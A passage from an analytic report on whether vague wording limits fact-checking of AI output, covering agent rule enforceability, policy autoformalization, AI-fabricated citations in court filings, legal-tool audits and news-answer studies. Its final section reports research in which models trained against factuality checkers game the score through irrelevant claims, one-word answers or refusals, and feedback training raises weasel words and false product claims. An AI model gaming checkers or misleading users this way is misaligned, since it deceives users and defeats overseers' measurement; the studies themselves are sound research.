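Simple checks were enough for 95% of the enforceable rules. Of the other 33 rules, some required a particular tone, and some depended on common sense, such as what counts as an "explicit" request for compensation. Others prohibited the agent from inventing information or required it to ask its questions in a fixed order. Rules like these can be clear even if a program can't easily enforce them.

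Rewording can make some of these rules enforceable. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking compensation until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". This is precise, but it would also block compensation for a customer who writes "I want my money back".

The 74% almost certainly overstates how checkable rules are in general. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 tests of agent safety and found that 61% gave the agent no safety rules. Another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the key term. Only seven tests stated rules that someone could verify, and two of the three rule sets in the table came from those seven. Language models wrote the third, the medical set, after the researchers asked for verifiable rules. The figure therefore describes what is possible when somebody tries to write checkable rules for an agent with a narrow job.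 Hong and colleagues add that the usual problem with the other tests was missing rules, which a developer can fix by writing them.

### Translating policies into logic

Engineers have also tried to translate whole policies into formal logic so that software can prove whether an answer complies. If vagueness were the main obstacle, we might expect vague words to make many of these translations fail.

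*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, a service that compares chatbot answers with a company's written policy. A language model first turns the policy into variables and rules. For a park's price list, one variable records whether it is low season, and one rule sets the low-season fee at 75% of the regular fee. Three models then separately translate a customer's question and the chatbot's answer into the same variables. If the translations agree, a program called a solver determines whether the answer follows from the policy, contradicts it, or could be right or wrong depending on unstated facts.

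If the translations don't agree, the system marks the text as ambiguous. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* explains that the system does this to avoid a verdict that might be wrong. The system uses a separate label for text it can't translate at all, such as a question about the weather when the policy covers staff benefits.

In a test of 1,689 decisions, the system wrongly approved only 10 answers, but it approved only 169 of the 1,131 correct ones (14.9%). With one translation instead of three, it approved 317 correct answers. Requiring the translations to agree therefore removed almost half of the correct approvals, which gives a rough idea of how often they diverged. The system failed to translate an answer into logic, and so gave no verdict, in 5 decisions (0.3%). An older system, LINC, failed in 696 (41%) on the same material, so most of its failures can't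 have been due to vague language.

Most of the causes that An and colleagues identify are also not vagueness. They had a language model revise rejected answers for up to five rounds. It repaired 83.3% of the answers that contradicted the policy, but only 40.0% of the untranslatable ones and 24.6% of the ambiguous ones. For the last two groups, revising the logical version of the policy, which might lack a variable or have two variables with overlapping meanings, worked better.

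They also studied an airline's refund policy in detail. It said that passengers "may be entitled" to a refund after a delay of at least five hours, but not whether this included passengers who had travelled anyway. The policy covered a death before the day of travel, but not one on the day itself. The airline could resolve these gaps and ambiguities by saying what it meant. After several hours of human revision, the system approved 20 of 44 correct answers instead of 11, and its wrong approvals fell from two to none.

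*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) translated each step of a model's reasoning into logic and checked whether it followed from a source, common sense or earlier steps. Only 15.2% of the arguments about tax law and 25.3% of those about biomedicine passed in full. Even on puzzles that can be solved from a short list of stated facts and rules, only 45.2% passed. Unsupported steps were the most common fault, ahead of text that the system couldn't translate.

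In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett used 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. A model translated each rule into logic, then back into English, then into logic again, and a solver checked whether the two logical versions matched. At first, 44.7% to 66.2% of the rules matched, depending on the model and the area of law. After errors were diagnosed and repaired, 77.9% to 94.7% matched. None of the repair methods worked on 26 of the rules, at least for one of the models. Amrollahi and colleagues attribute these failures to missing vocabulary, nested conditions, exceptions, and numerical limits that depend on something else. A match doesn't guarantee a faithful translation. A separate language model judged that about 16% of the matching rules had changed in meaning.

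A rule can be translated successfully and still be vague. A model can translate "the disclosure is adequate" into a true-or-false variable called "disclosureIsAdequate". The solver can reason with that variable, but someone still has to decide which value to enter. Rhodes found such a variable in one of his own tests. It recorded whether an agent had given advice about restructuring a debt, and a language model filled it in the same way every time, which made a judgment look like a stable fact. Failed translations are therefore a poor measure of vagueness, because many have other causes and vague rules can still be translated successfully.

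Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, suggest handling such words by looking for two formulas, one sufficient for the statement and one necessary for it, rather than a single formula that captures it exactly. In the earlier example of rents that "rose sharply", where the disputed band is 6 to 10%, "rose by more than 10%" is sufficient and "rose by at least 6%" is necessary. A rise of 12% therefore supports the claim, a rise of 3% refutes it, and a rise of 8% gets no verdict. When the statement is in ordinary language, a language model has to judge whether these implications hold, so the verdicts are guaranteed to be correct only if every implication the model accepts is correct.

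## Errors found in court filings, legal research tools and news answers

If the most harmful AI errors are clear-cut, court filings should show it. Lawyers cite earlier judgments, which opponents and judges can look up, and a judge who finds a false one will often write about it. The fullest record is Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material an AI system made up. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database held 2,334 cases by late November 2026.

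Most of the errors in the database are plain falsehoods. But it contains only errors that somebody noticed, and citing a case that doesn't exist is the easiest error to notice. Researchers who test AI answers without waiting for complaints find fewer inventions and more misreadings.

### What judges have caught

Charlotin sorts errors into four types. A fabricated item is a case, law or exhibit that does not exist. A false quote attributes words to a real source that does not contain them. A misrepresented source is real but does not say what the filing claims. An outdated source is an overturned judgment or a repealed law.

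The table covers 147 decisions that Charlotin labelled, dated 4 to 17 November 2025, 9 to 23 January 2026 and 19 to 29 May 2026. One decision can involve several types of error, so the percentages of decisions add up to more than 100.

| Type of error | Decisions with at least one | Individual errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 128 (87%) | 227 (56%) |
| False quote | 39 (27%) | 65 (16%) |
| Misrepresented | 66 (45%) | 109 (27%) |
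| Outdated | 4 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
| Total | 147 | 405 |

Almost all of the decisions involve fabrication, but it accounts for only a little over half of the errors. Burton's *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases* similarly found invented cases or citations in 91% of 342 American cases up to October 2025.

Checking for a fabricated judgment or a false quote doesn't require interpreting a vague word, only finding out whether a court issued the judgment and whether the quoted words appear in it. These two types account for 72% of the errors, and at least one of them appears in 144 of the 147 decisions. The other three rest on misrepresentation alone.

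The counts of individual errors are rough. Charlotin logged one fabricated case in *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, although his own citation-checking program had found at least two, along with several misrepresentations. The database probably undercounts misrepresentations in particular, because a judge who has already found a fake case in a brief has little reason to read the real ones closely.

In October 2026, Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers, and the database flagged only 116 of them as having led to a professional sanction. Some entries are also less certain than others. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, warns that his own British list mixes confirmed, suspected and disputed cases, and that being on it does not prove anyone used AI.

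### A fake case and a false correction

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in New York decided in June 2023. A man had sued an airline for an injury, and the airline asked the court to dismiss the claim. His lawyers' research subscription gave them limited access to federal judgments, so they used ChatGPT. Their brief cited at least six decisions that no court had issued, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the decisions, the man's lawyers stood by them and filed what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

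Checking whether *Varghese* exists takes a couple of minutes with a good set of court records, but the check's reliability depends on the source. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial databases of American law, both imported the fake opinion's full text after Castel attached it to his own ruling as an example. The imported text included links to the other fake cases it cited. Both databases removed it within a few days, but until then someone who looked up *Varghese* might well have found it.

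Charlotin's entry for *Mata* lists 10 fabrications, one false quote and seven misrepresentations. It names six of the fake cases but doesn't describe any of the misrepresentations. Misrepresentations get much less attention than fake citations, but they made up 39% of the logged errors even in the case that made fake citations famous.

*Leiske v. Kidd*, a recent case in Delaware's Court of Chancery, shows how close the types are to each other. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), a lawyer filed a brief that cited real judgments but included quotations that did not appear in them. After somebody pointed this out, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees under its AI policy. In November 2026 the court ordered him to pay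 $2,500 himself.

The lawyer corrected the brief by removing the quotation marks, which turned the false quotes into misrepresentations. This left the brief's account of the law just as false but made the error harder to find. Anybody could have exposed the false quotes by searching the judgment for the quoted words, but exposing the misrepresentations required reading the judgment and comparing it with the brief.

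An Oregon court took a similar view in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. Fake cases had been deleted from a filing, but the statements of law they were meant to support remained. The court described this as a coverup rather than a correction. According to Vaquill AI, the amount in that case, $110,204.38, is the largest in the database for an American case involving a lawyer.

### Plain misreadings and arguable ones

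"Misrepresented" can describe anything from a clear error to a debatable reading. Suppose a court ruled that two days' notice was unreasonably short. A brief that cites the ruling as approving two days is plainly wrong. A brief that cites it to show that four days is also too short is stretching it, and two good lawyers could disagree about whether the ruling "supports" the point. Lawyers often stretch precedents this way, with or without AI.

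Charlotin rarely records what the misrepresentation was, so the entries can't be divided into plain and arguable errors. Some real examples are certainly plain. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes a brief that said a Pennsylvania court had emphasised that people suing for defamation must show the precise content and origin of the statements, when the judgment contains nothing like that.

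*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) provides a better sample. It tested AI research tools sold to lawyers and explained 20 of the errors in detail. Judging by those explanations, 17 are clear-cut. Westlaw's tool gave the opposite of the Supreme Court's holding in *Robers v. United States*. It also described a later Nebraska case as reversing a US Supreme Court ruling on federal law, which no state court can do. In a dispute about the online game *Second Life*, it presented a promise by the defendant as a finding by the court.

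The other three leave some room for argument:

- Lexis+ AI wrote that a federal appeals court had not "definitively" ruled on the test for a certain kind of retaliation claim. The court had addressed the question in a recent case, and the rulings that pointed the other way were older and came from lower courts.
- Ask Practical Law AI said that the rule on dying declarations could apply to "any case where these specific conditions are met". The rule covers only homicide prosecutions and civil cases, so the sentence is false unless those limits are among the conditions.
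- Westlaw's tool reported a holding that a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court really had made, but which a larger group of the same court's judges later overruled. The sentence is true as history and false as a statement of current law.

Only the first of these depends on a vague word. The second is ambiguous, and the third is underspecified because it omits the date on which the holding is supposed to be good law.

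One of the 17 plain errors also depends on the date. Ask Practical Law AI answered that people under domestic-violence restraining orders could be barred from buying a gun in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. According to the article it cited, the Fifth Circuit had found the federal ban on gun possession by people under these orders unconstitutional. The answer was wrong when the researchers ran their test in spring 2024, but the Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit that June.

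Three arguable errors out of 20 is 15%. The true rate could be quite different, because Magesh and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, and errors that are easy to explain make better illustrations. Even a random sample with this result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%.

If 15% of the misrepresentations in court filings are arguable, arguable errors make up about 4% of all the errors in the table. If 38% are arguable, the share is about 10%. It can't exceed 27% unless some of the other types of error are arguable too, and it's hard to see how citing a nonexistent case could be. An arguable error isn't necessarily borderline, as the second and third examples show.

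### Why caught errors look so clear

These percentages describe only the errors that courts caught, a limit the UNC Law Library also notes ("we are only seeing the instances when someone got caught"). An opposing lawyer who looks up a fake case finds nothing and knows at once that something is wrong, but to catch a misrepresentation she has to read a real judgment, perhaps a long one. If the brief's reading of that judgment is arguable, she will say it is mistaken, and the judge may agree, but neither has much reason to mention AI, so the case never enters the database.

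So while disputes tend to overrepresent borderline claims, caught errors overrepresent clear ones.

We can estimate the effect on the table. Let *c* be the number of fabrications and false quotes that courts caught (292), and *m* the number of misrepresented or outdated sources that they caught (113). Let *r* be the chance of catching one of the second group divided by the chance of catching one of the first. The second group's share of all errors, caught or not, is then

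*s* = (*m* / *r*) / (*c* + *m* / *r*)

| Relative chance of being caught (*r*) | Misrepresented or outdated, as a share of all errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 28% |
| 1/2 | 44% |
| 1/4 | 61% |
| 1/10 | 79% |

If courts are a quarter as likely to catch a misrepresentation as a fake case, most errors in filings are misrepresentations, even though these are a small minority of the errors in the database. If 15% of misrepresentations are arguable, they would make up about 9% of all errors. The share could be higher, because arguable misreadings are probably harder to catch than plain ones.

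Nobody has measured *r* for judges and opposing lawyers, but a test of automated checkers by Liu and colleagues gives a hint. They took excerpts from appellate briefs filed before 2022, planted errors in half of them, and added 300 statements by language models about what a court had held. The checkers could search a free case-law database and the web. Almost all found more than 80% of the nonexistent cases and of the citations that paired one case's name with another's reference. GPT-5 also found 83% of the misrepresentations, but weaker models found only around half of these and of the altered quotes. So *r* is roughly 0.6 for the weaker models and fairly close to 1 for GPT-5. Judges may do worse than either because they have hundreds of other cases to decide.

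GPT-5 had more trouble finding wrong page numbers than any other type of error, including misrepresentations, and caught only 53% of them. The checkers missed these errors largely because the official page numbers of many judgments are available only through paid databases, not because page numbers are vague. How easily people notice an error is therefore a poor guide to how clear-cut it is.

An error can also be clear-cut but do very little damage. Liu and colleagues created false quotes by replacing a word or two with synonyms, such as changing "falls within those carve-outs" to "resides within those exclusions". Anyone who checked the new quotation against the court's judgment would call it false, but it would mislead hardly anyone about the law.

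A fake citation may do little harm once somebody catches it. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, an AFP story of June 2026, describes a lawyer who asked Claude to correct the invented quotations in a draft and then filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were absent from the rulings or misrepresented them. He fined the lawyer $1,000 but still granted part of the lawyer's request. Undetected errors can end up in a judgment. Charlotin lists both a lawyer and a judge as having relied on AI in *H. C. v. Contreras*, a California case from May 2026, with one fabricated case and one misrepresented legal rule. The appeals court reversed the judgment.

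A misrepresentation that goes unnoticed may account for more of the loss share than a fake case that the other side exposes within a week, because someone is more likely to act on it. We can't tell how much more from the database, because it records penalties for the person who filed the document, not the damage to anyone who relied on it.

Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. He largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline. The mix of errors may also be changing. The Fifth Circuit said in February that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law (Calvert 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Charlotin's labels do not show such a shift up to May. Misrepresentations were 29% of the logged errors in the November sample, 25% in January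 and 27% in May. These figures would hardly change, however, if misrepresentations were increasing but courts rarely caught them.

### Testing legal tools without waiting for a complaint

To avoid the bias, researchers have to choose the questions beforehand and check every answer. Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test. In spring 2024, they put the questions to three commercial tools: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. All three tools retrieve real legal documents before writing an answer, and their makers had advertised this as a way to avoid or nearly eliminate hallucinations.

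The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded. An answer was incorrect if it contained any false information. A correct answer was misgrounded if it cited a source that did not support it. For example, an answer that correctly says the Constitution protects same-sex marriage is misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. Refusals and correct answers without a citation counted as incomplete.

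| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% |

About 46% of Ask Practical Law AI's complete answers were hallucinated, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI. Ask Practical Law AI looks as reliable as Lexis+ AI in the last column only because it so often failed to give a complete answer.

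These rates may not apply to today's tools, which run on much newer models. The questions were also deliberately hard, and many concerned recent changes in the law or points on which courts disagree. Westlaw's answers were the longest, at 350 words on average, so they had more chances to contain a false statement.

Only one of the 20 errors that Magesh and colleagues explained involves an invented authority, a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules, whereas fabrications are 56% of errors in the court database. Part of the difference comes from the tools. *Mata* and many of the other court cases involved general chatbots, and a system that retrieves real cases is less likely to invent them. The rest may be because people miss more of the misreadings of real cases, which Magesh and colleagues think are potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to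 spot.

Such misreadings reach the courts. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

The audit also gives some idea of how often experts disagree about errors like these. A fourth evaluator, who had not discussed the answers with the first three, regraded 48 of them using only the written instructions. The new grades matched the old ones for 41 of the 48 answers (85.4%), with a kappa of 0.77. If all seven disagreements were about borderline claims, vagueness would affect 15% of answers, but the researchers didn't sort the disagreements by cause.

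Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that groundedness "may exist on a spectrum". A case that a higher court has overruled no longer supports a statement about current law, but it may still give a lawyer a useful place to start. The team counted citations to such cases as misgrounded. Another team could reasonably have been more lenient and found a lower hallucination rate while agreeing on every fact about every case.

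Liu and colleagues ran a newer test of general chatbots. They gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight generations of ChatGPT models and looked up the more than 8,000 citations in the responses. Early GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The increase doesn't fit well with Charlotin's explanation for the recent fall in court cases, although models have improved considerably since GPT-5.1, and lawyers may have become more careful.

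The researchers counted a citation as hallucinated only if the case did not exist or its name and reference did not match. They note that this captures only the most obvious errors, so their count is a lower bound. Because this rule counts only clear-cut errors, the experiment can't show what share of all errors is clear-cut.

Some of the faults that hurt a client most can occur in a brief where every sentence is true. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes recent tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that their client did not need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. A lawyer who knows the case has to judge whether a concession was wise, and two lawyers might disagree. In the same tests, models also relied on decisions that courts had since set aside, which is a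 clear-cut error if the checker looks up what later happened to the decision.

### News answers and medical notes

Checking news answers requires more judgment than checking legal citations. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study of more than 3,000 answers by AI assistants to questions about the news. Journalists assessed the answers' accuracy and sourcing, and whether they separated opinion from fact, avoided editorialising and gave enough context. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Of all answers, 31% had significant sourcing problems and 20% had significant accuracy problems.

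The two figures add up to 51%, but only 45% of answers had any significant issue, so at least 6% had problems of both kinds. Since 31% had a sourcing problem, at most 14% had a significant issue without one. Answers that failed only on judgment (opinion, editorialising or context) must fall within that 14%, so they were at most 31% of the faulty answers. The true share could be much lower, because some of the 14% probably had accuracy problems.

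Some of the other 69% of faulty answers may still require judgment. If an assistant credits a broadcaster with a story it never ran, the broadcaster can confirm the error by searching its archive. But if the assistant links to a story that supports most of a sentence but not all of it, someone has to decide whether that is a sourcing problem and whether it is significant. An answer can also have both a sourcing problem and slanted wording, and the slant may be worse. The study is good evidence that matters of judgment were rarely the only thing wrong with an answer, but weaker evidence about how often they did the most harm.

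Missing context is also hard to check, because an omission is not a claim. In May 2026 a Canadian Broadcasting Corporation story, reposted on home.social's *#aihallucinations* page, reported on an audit of AI note-taking tools intended for doctors in Ontario. The tools had produced hallucinations and incorrect information, as well as incomplete information. If a note says that a patient takes 40 mg of a drug when she takes 4 mg, a checker with her prescription can refute it. But if the note leaves out her penicillin allergy, every sentence in it may still be true, and a claim-by-claim check could find nothing wrong. To find the omission, someone has to go back to the conversation and decide what the note should have included. Her allergy clearly belongs in the note and her holiday plans don't, but doctors could disagree about a headache she mentioned in passing.

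## Whether AI systems turn to vaguer wording when facts are checked

Counts of borderline claims describe existing AI systems, but checking could change how future ones write. If checkers penalise only clear errors, training a system to pass the check may teach it to avoid clear claims. An editor under the same pressure might replace a doubtful date with "some time ago", and the Delaware lawyer did something similar when he deleted the quotation marks from his false quotes. So vagueness could block few checks now but many in a few years. Critics of the truthfulness standard that Evans and colleagues proposed had a similar worry.

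### Less specific or vague

Suppose a system is unsure whether an architect moved to Paris in 1950. It could write "in the 1950s", which is less specific but just as easy to check, since a move in 1948 would refute it. It could also write "some time ago", which is so vague that hardly any date would refute it.

Both changes remove clear-cut errors, but only the first makes the text more accurate. Suppose 100 claims include 10 clear-cut errors and 2 misleading borderline claims, and the system then rewrites six of the errors:

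| | Clear-cut errors | Faulty borderline claims | Error share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 2 | 17% |
| Six errors become true but less specific | 4 | 2 | 33% |
| Six errors become vague and still mislead | 4 | 8 | 67% |

The error share rises in both cases, so a rise would not confirm the objection. The number of faulty claims falls from 12 to 6 in the first case and stays at 12 in the second.

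### What the scoring rules reward

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train systems for factual accuracy. The system writes several answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Whether training makes vague wording more likely therefore depends on how the program scores it.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used a program that extracts the verifiable claims from an answer and searches the web for support. The main part of their score is

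*F* / (*T* + 1)

where *F* is the number of supported claims and *T* is the number of verifiable ones. An answer with eight supported claims and two false ones scores 8/11, or 0.73. If the system makes the two false claims so vague that the program ignores them, the score rises to 8/9, or 0.89. If it replaces them with true claims that are less specific, the score is 10/11, or 0.91. Under this rule vagueness beats error, but a checkable claim beats vagueness, provided the system knows enough to make one.

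Other grading rules are more generous to vague answers. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, told their grader not to penalise general answers. It accepts "Something" when the right answer is a lion, and "Somebody wrote it" for the author of *The Great Gatsby*. This makes sense for testing whether a less specific answer is false, but training on that score alone would not reward a system for being specific.

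Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, tried to stop systems from using vague wording to get around fact-checking. A separate model judges whether the claims in an answer are objective, self-contained and independently verifiable. If the answer falls below the threshold, the whole answer scores −1. Otherwise each correct claim adds 0.4 and each wrong one subtracts 0.6, so a claim is worth including only if it is more than 60% likely to be correct. With the full method, which also drops claims the system is unsure of, the accuracy of claims in biographies rose from 45.7% to 65.9%. The safeguard depends on the judging model, which is small and might well accept "belvarone was well tolerated" as objective.

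Training can also reward detail directly. *InFact* (2025) distinguishes correct answers by how much information they give, so "Honolulu" is a better answer than "United States" when the question is where Barack Obama was born.

### How much detail accuracy costs

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, measured what a system loses by being less specific. They asked Google's PaLM 2 models factual questions and accepted correct answers at several levels of detail. For the birthplace of Fiona Lewis, they accepted "Westcliff-on-Sea", "Essex" or "England". Their method samples several answers and then outputs what they have in common.

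With the smaller of two models, wrong answers fell from 50% to about 36%, while correct but less specific answers rose from about 5% to 20%. The model declined to answer 7% of the questions. Correct answers at full detail fell from about 45% to 37%, so the model lost a little over one of these for every two errors it avoided. Instructing the model to say "I don't know" when unsure removed about as many errors, but the model then declined 20% of the questions.

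Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, ran similar tests on newer models. They measure the information in a correct date as

*G* = log(1000 / *w*) / log(1000 / *d*)

where *w* is the length in years of the period the answer names, and *d* is one day. A full date scores 1, a year 0.54, a decade 0.36 and a century 0.18. "In the 1950s" thus keeps two thirds of the information in "in 1950". "Some time ago" names no definite period, so the formula can't be applied to it.

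For comparison, Ellinger and Groh reduced the models' answers about famous people's birth and death dates to a fixed level of detail, choosing the level that worked best for each model. The last two columns below are derived from their formula, assuming every original answer was a full date. If some were not, these columns slightly overstate the loss.

| Model | Cut to | Accuracy before and after | Information lost | Loss per point of accuracy |
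|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | Century | 14% to 87% | 82% | 1.1% |
| Ministral 3 3B | Year | 38% to 75% | 46% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Year | 50% to 83% | 46% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Year | 61% to 84% | 46% | 2.0% |

Each point of accuracy gained meant losing between 1% and 2% of the information in a full date. Qwen, which was the most accurate to begin with, lost the most per point because the cut also removed correct days and months.

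A system can avoid some of this waste by being less specific only when it is unsure. Ellinger and Groh asked each model the same question 20 times and trained it to give the most specific answer that at least 16 of the responses supported. They scored each answer by how much information it gave, with −1 for an error. Ministral's average score for dates was 0.30 after this training, compared with 0.15 when they cut every date to the year. But LFM barely improved on the fixed cut, and Gemma did worse, scoring 0.16 after training compared with 0.30 for the fixed cut.

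On other kinds of question, all four trained models were more likely to become less specific when the original model had been less confident. This is the harmless version of the change the objection predicts. The score for dates also doesn't reward vagueness, because it counts a substantive answer that doesn't fit the scale as an error.

Ellinger and Groh also compared the models' answers with generic ones such as "an author". They ranked a correct answer above a refusal and a refusal above an error, and if both answers were correct, the more specific one won. The generic answers still won more often than they lost against every model, trained or untrained. "An author wrote it" is not vague, and anyone can confirm it, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which author. A scoring rule can therefore favour uninformative claims without favouring borderline ones.

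### When less specific wording becomes vague

In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, making claims more general raised their accuracy on two sets of questions. Their method, conformal linguistic calibration, samples 100 answers to a question, groups those with the same meaning, and writes increasingly general claims that cover more of the groups. It then uses questions with known answers to choose how general the claims must be to reach a target accuracy.

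They also trained a model to rewrite claims at a requested level of confidence. It changed "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" first to "in the year 1994" and then, when asked for more confidence, to "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate". The first rewrite could be checked against a register of births, but the second could not. The model also changed a claim that a film director uses non-linear narratives to one about "complex and unconventional narrative structures". But when it placed the village of Kadegaon in "a district of Maharashtra, India" instead of naming the district, the claim could still be checked on a map.

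About three of the 11 examples that Jiang and colleagues print end in vague wording. They chose the 11 as illustrations, so the proportion means little, but the examples show that a system rewarded for safe claims can produce vague ones. When the researchers asked an untrained model to be less specific, it did worse, often replacing names with "someone" or "something".

### What training for accuracy did to answers

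Chen and colleagues trained a small Llama model in several ways and tested it on six sets of questions that call for long answers. Precision in the table is the share of verifiable claims that the search supported. The last column shows how often another model preferred the new answer to the original model's.

| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | |
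| Imitating its own most accurate answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Reward for precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Reward for precision and number of supported claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Reward for precision and answer quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

With imitation, answers lost about half a supported claim for each point of precision gained. The rewards raised precision without reducing the number of supported claims, so greater accuracy doesn't always mean less detail. But two of the rewards made the answers worse by adding true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and then recited facts about immigration law.

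The number of supported claims is also a poor measure of how specific they are. "Born on 12 May 1954" and "born in the 1950s" each count as one claim, and a vague sentence may not count at all. A model could score higher on both precision and detail while its dates and other sentences became vaguer.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce five training methods, including this one, and found almost no significant improvement over the untrained model on a common set of tests. In their version of Chen and colleagues' method, 36% of the biographies contained supported claims that were irrelevant to the request. A second method reduced long answers to one word. A model trained with a third method declined most questions on a difficult quiz, which raised its score because the score excluded refusals.

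Amatya and colleagues gave Chen and colleagues' method only a tenth of its original training, so their result is weak evidence against the method. They do show that training against a checker can produce evasive answers. The evasions they describe are irrelevance, brevity and refusal, all easier to spot than a borderline claim.

### How readers respond

Developers also want readers to trust their systems, so it matters whether people mind less precise answers. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025, AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society) tested this in an experiment with 148 employees of one company, working in 22 countries. Each read four biographies by ChatGPT, in which human reviewers had found about 43% of the individual facts to be wrong. Participants imagined they were journalists. For each biography, they judged whether one statement about the person was correct, and they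 could check the person's Wikipedia page.

Each participant saw one of five versions. Trust and the two quality ratings run from 1 to 5.

| Version | People | Trust | Perceived correctness | Perceived completeness | Right judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27 | 3.22 | 3.15 | 3.45 | 78% |
| Doubtful parts highlighted | 29 | 3.23 | 2.78 | 3.39 | 66% |
| Reliable parts highlighted | 30 | 3.31 | 3.17 | 3.61 | 78% |
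| Doubtful parts removed | 33 | 3.87 | 3.77 | 3.07 | 86% |
| Doubtful parts made less precise | 29 | 3.87 | 3.78 | 3.43 | 90% |

The two versions that removed the doubtful parts or made them less precise had significantly higher trust and perceived correctness than any other version. Participants also made significantly more correct judgements with these two versions than when the doubtful parts were highlighted, but not significantly more than with the original. Completeness and willingness to use the system did not differ significantly.

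These results would give a developer a reason to prefer less precise wording. But the extra trust was deserved, because the researchers knew which facts were wrong and corrected the rewrites by hand. The objection is about wording that hides an error, which they did not test. The wording they did test was also not necessarily vague. Do and Geyer call it "ambiguity", but their example changes "moving to Paris in 1950" to "moving to another country in the 1950s", which a checker could refute. They did ask the rewriting model for "vague or ambiguous" facts, so some of the other rewrites may have been harder to check.

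### Evasive wording before and after training

The closest measurement of vague wording comes from *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It compared Llama models before and after training on human feedback, which makes a model more likely to give answers that people rate highly. An AI judge looked for several kinds of evasive or misleading language, including "weasel words" (such as "many experts say") and "empty rhetoric" (fluent text with no substance).

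| Test | Increase in weasel words | Increase in empty rhetoric |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated shop | 26.8% | 39.8% |
| Advice from 100 kinds of AI assistant | 9.9% | 9.4% |
| Political questions | 9.8% | 6.1% |

These increases don't show what happens when somebody checks the facts, because the training rewarded user satisfaction. The models also made more definite claims that the data didn't support. When the shop's data didn't say whether a product had a feature the customer wanted, one model claimed that it did in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% afterwards. When the data showed that the feature was missing, false claims that the product had it rose from 11.8% to 67.9%, and anyone with the product's specifications could refute those claims.

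The labels are also uncertain. Human raters agreed little with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.03 to 0.18), although the AI judge matched the majority of raters in 70% to 90% of cases. Weasel words can also make a claim weak rather than vague. For example, "Our product may help in some cases" is hard to refute mainly because it claims so little.

In the simulated shop, weasel words did less damage than true statements chosen to mislead. Before training, the misleading truths lowered the value of customers' decisions by 0.49 on the study's scale, and weasel words lowered it by 0.15. After training, misleading truths lowered it by 0.89, and weasel words had no significant effect. An increase in vague wording therefore doesn't necessarily mean that vagueness causes a larger share of the loss.

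Liang and colleagues' before-and-after comparison used the now-old Llama 2 and Llama 3, while Ellinger and Groh's tests of newer models measured specificity. No study found so far shows a rise in borderline claims after training for factual accuracy. A direct test would be to train two copies of a current model, one with a score that ignores vague sentences and one with a score that penalises them. Judges who knew the facts but not which copy wrote each answer could then count the borderline claims.

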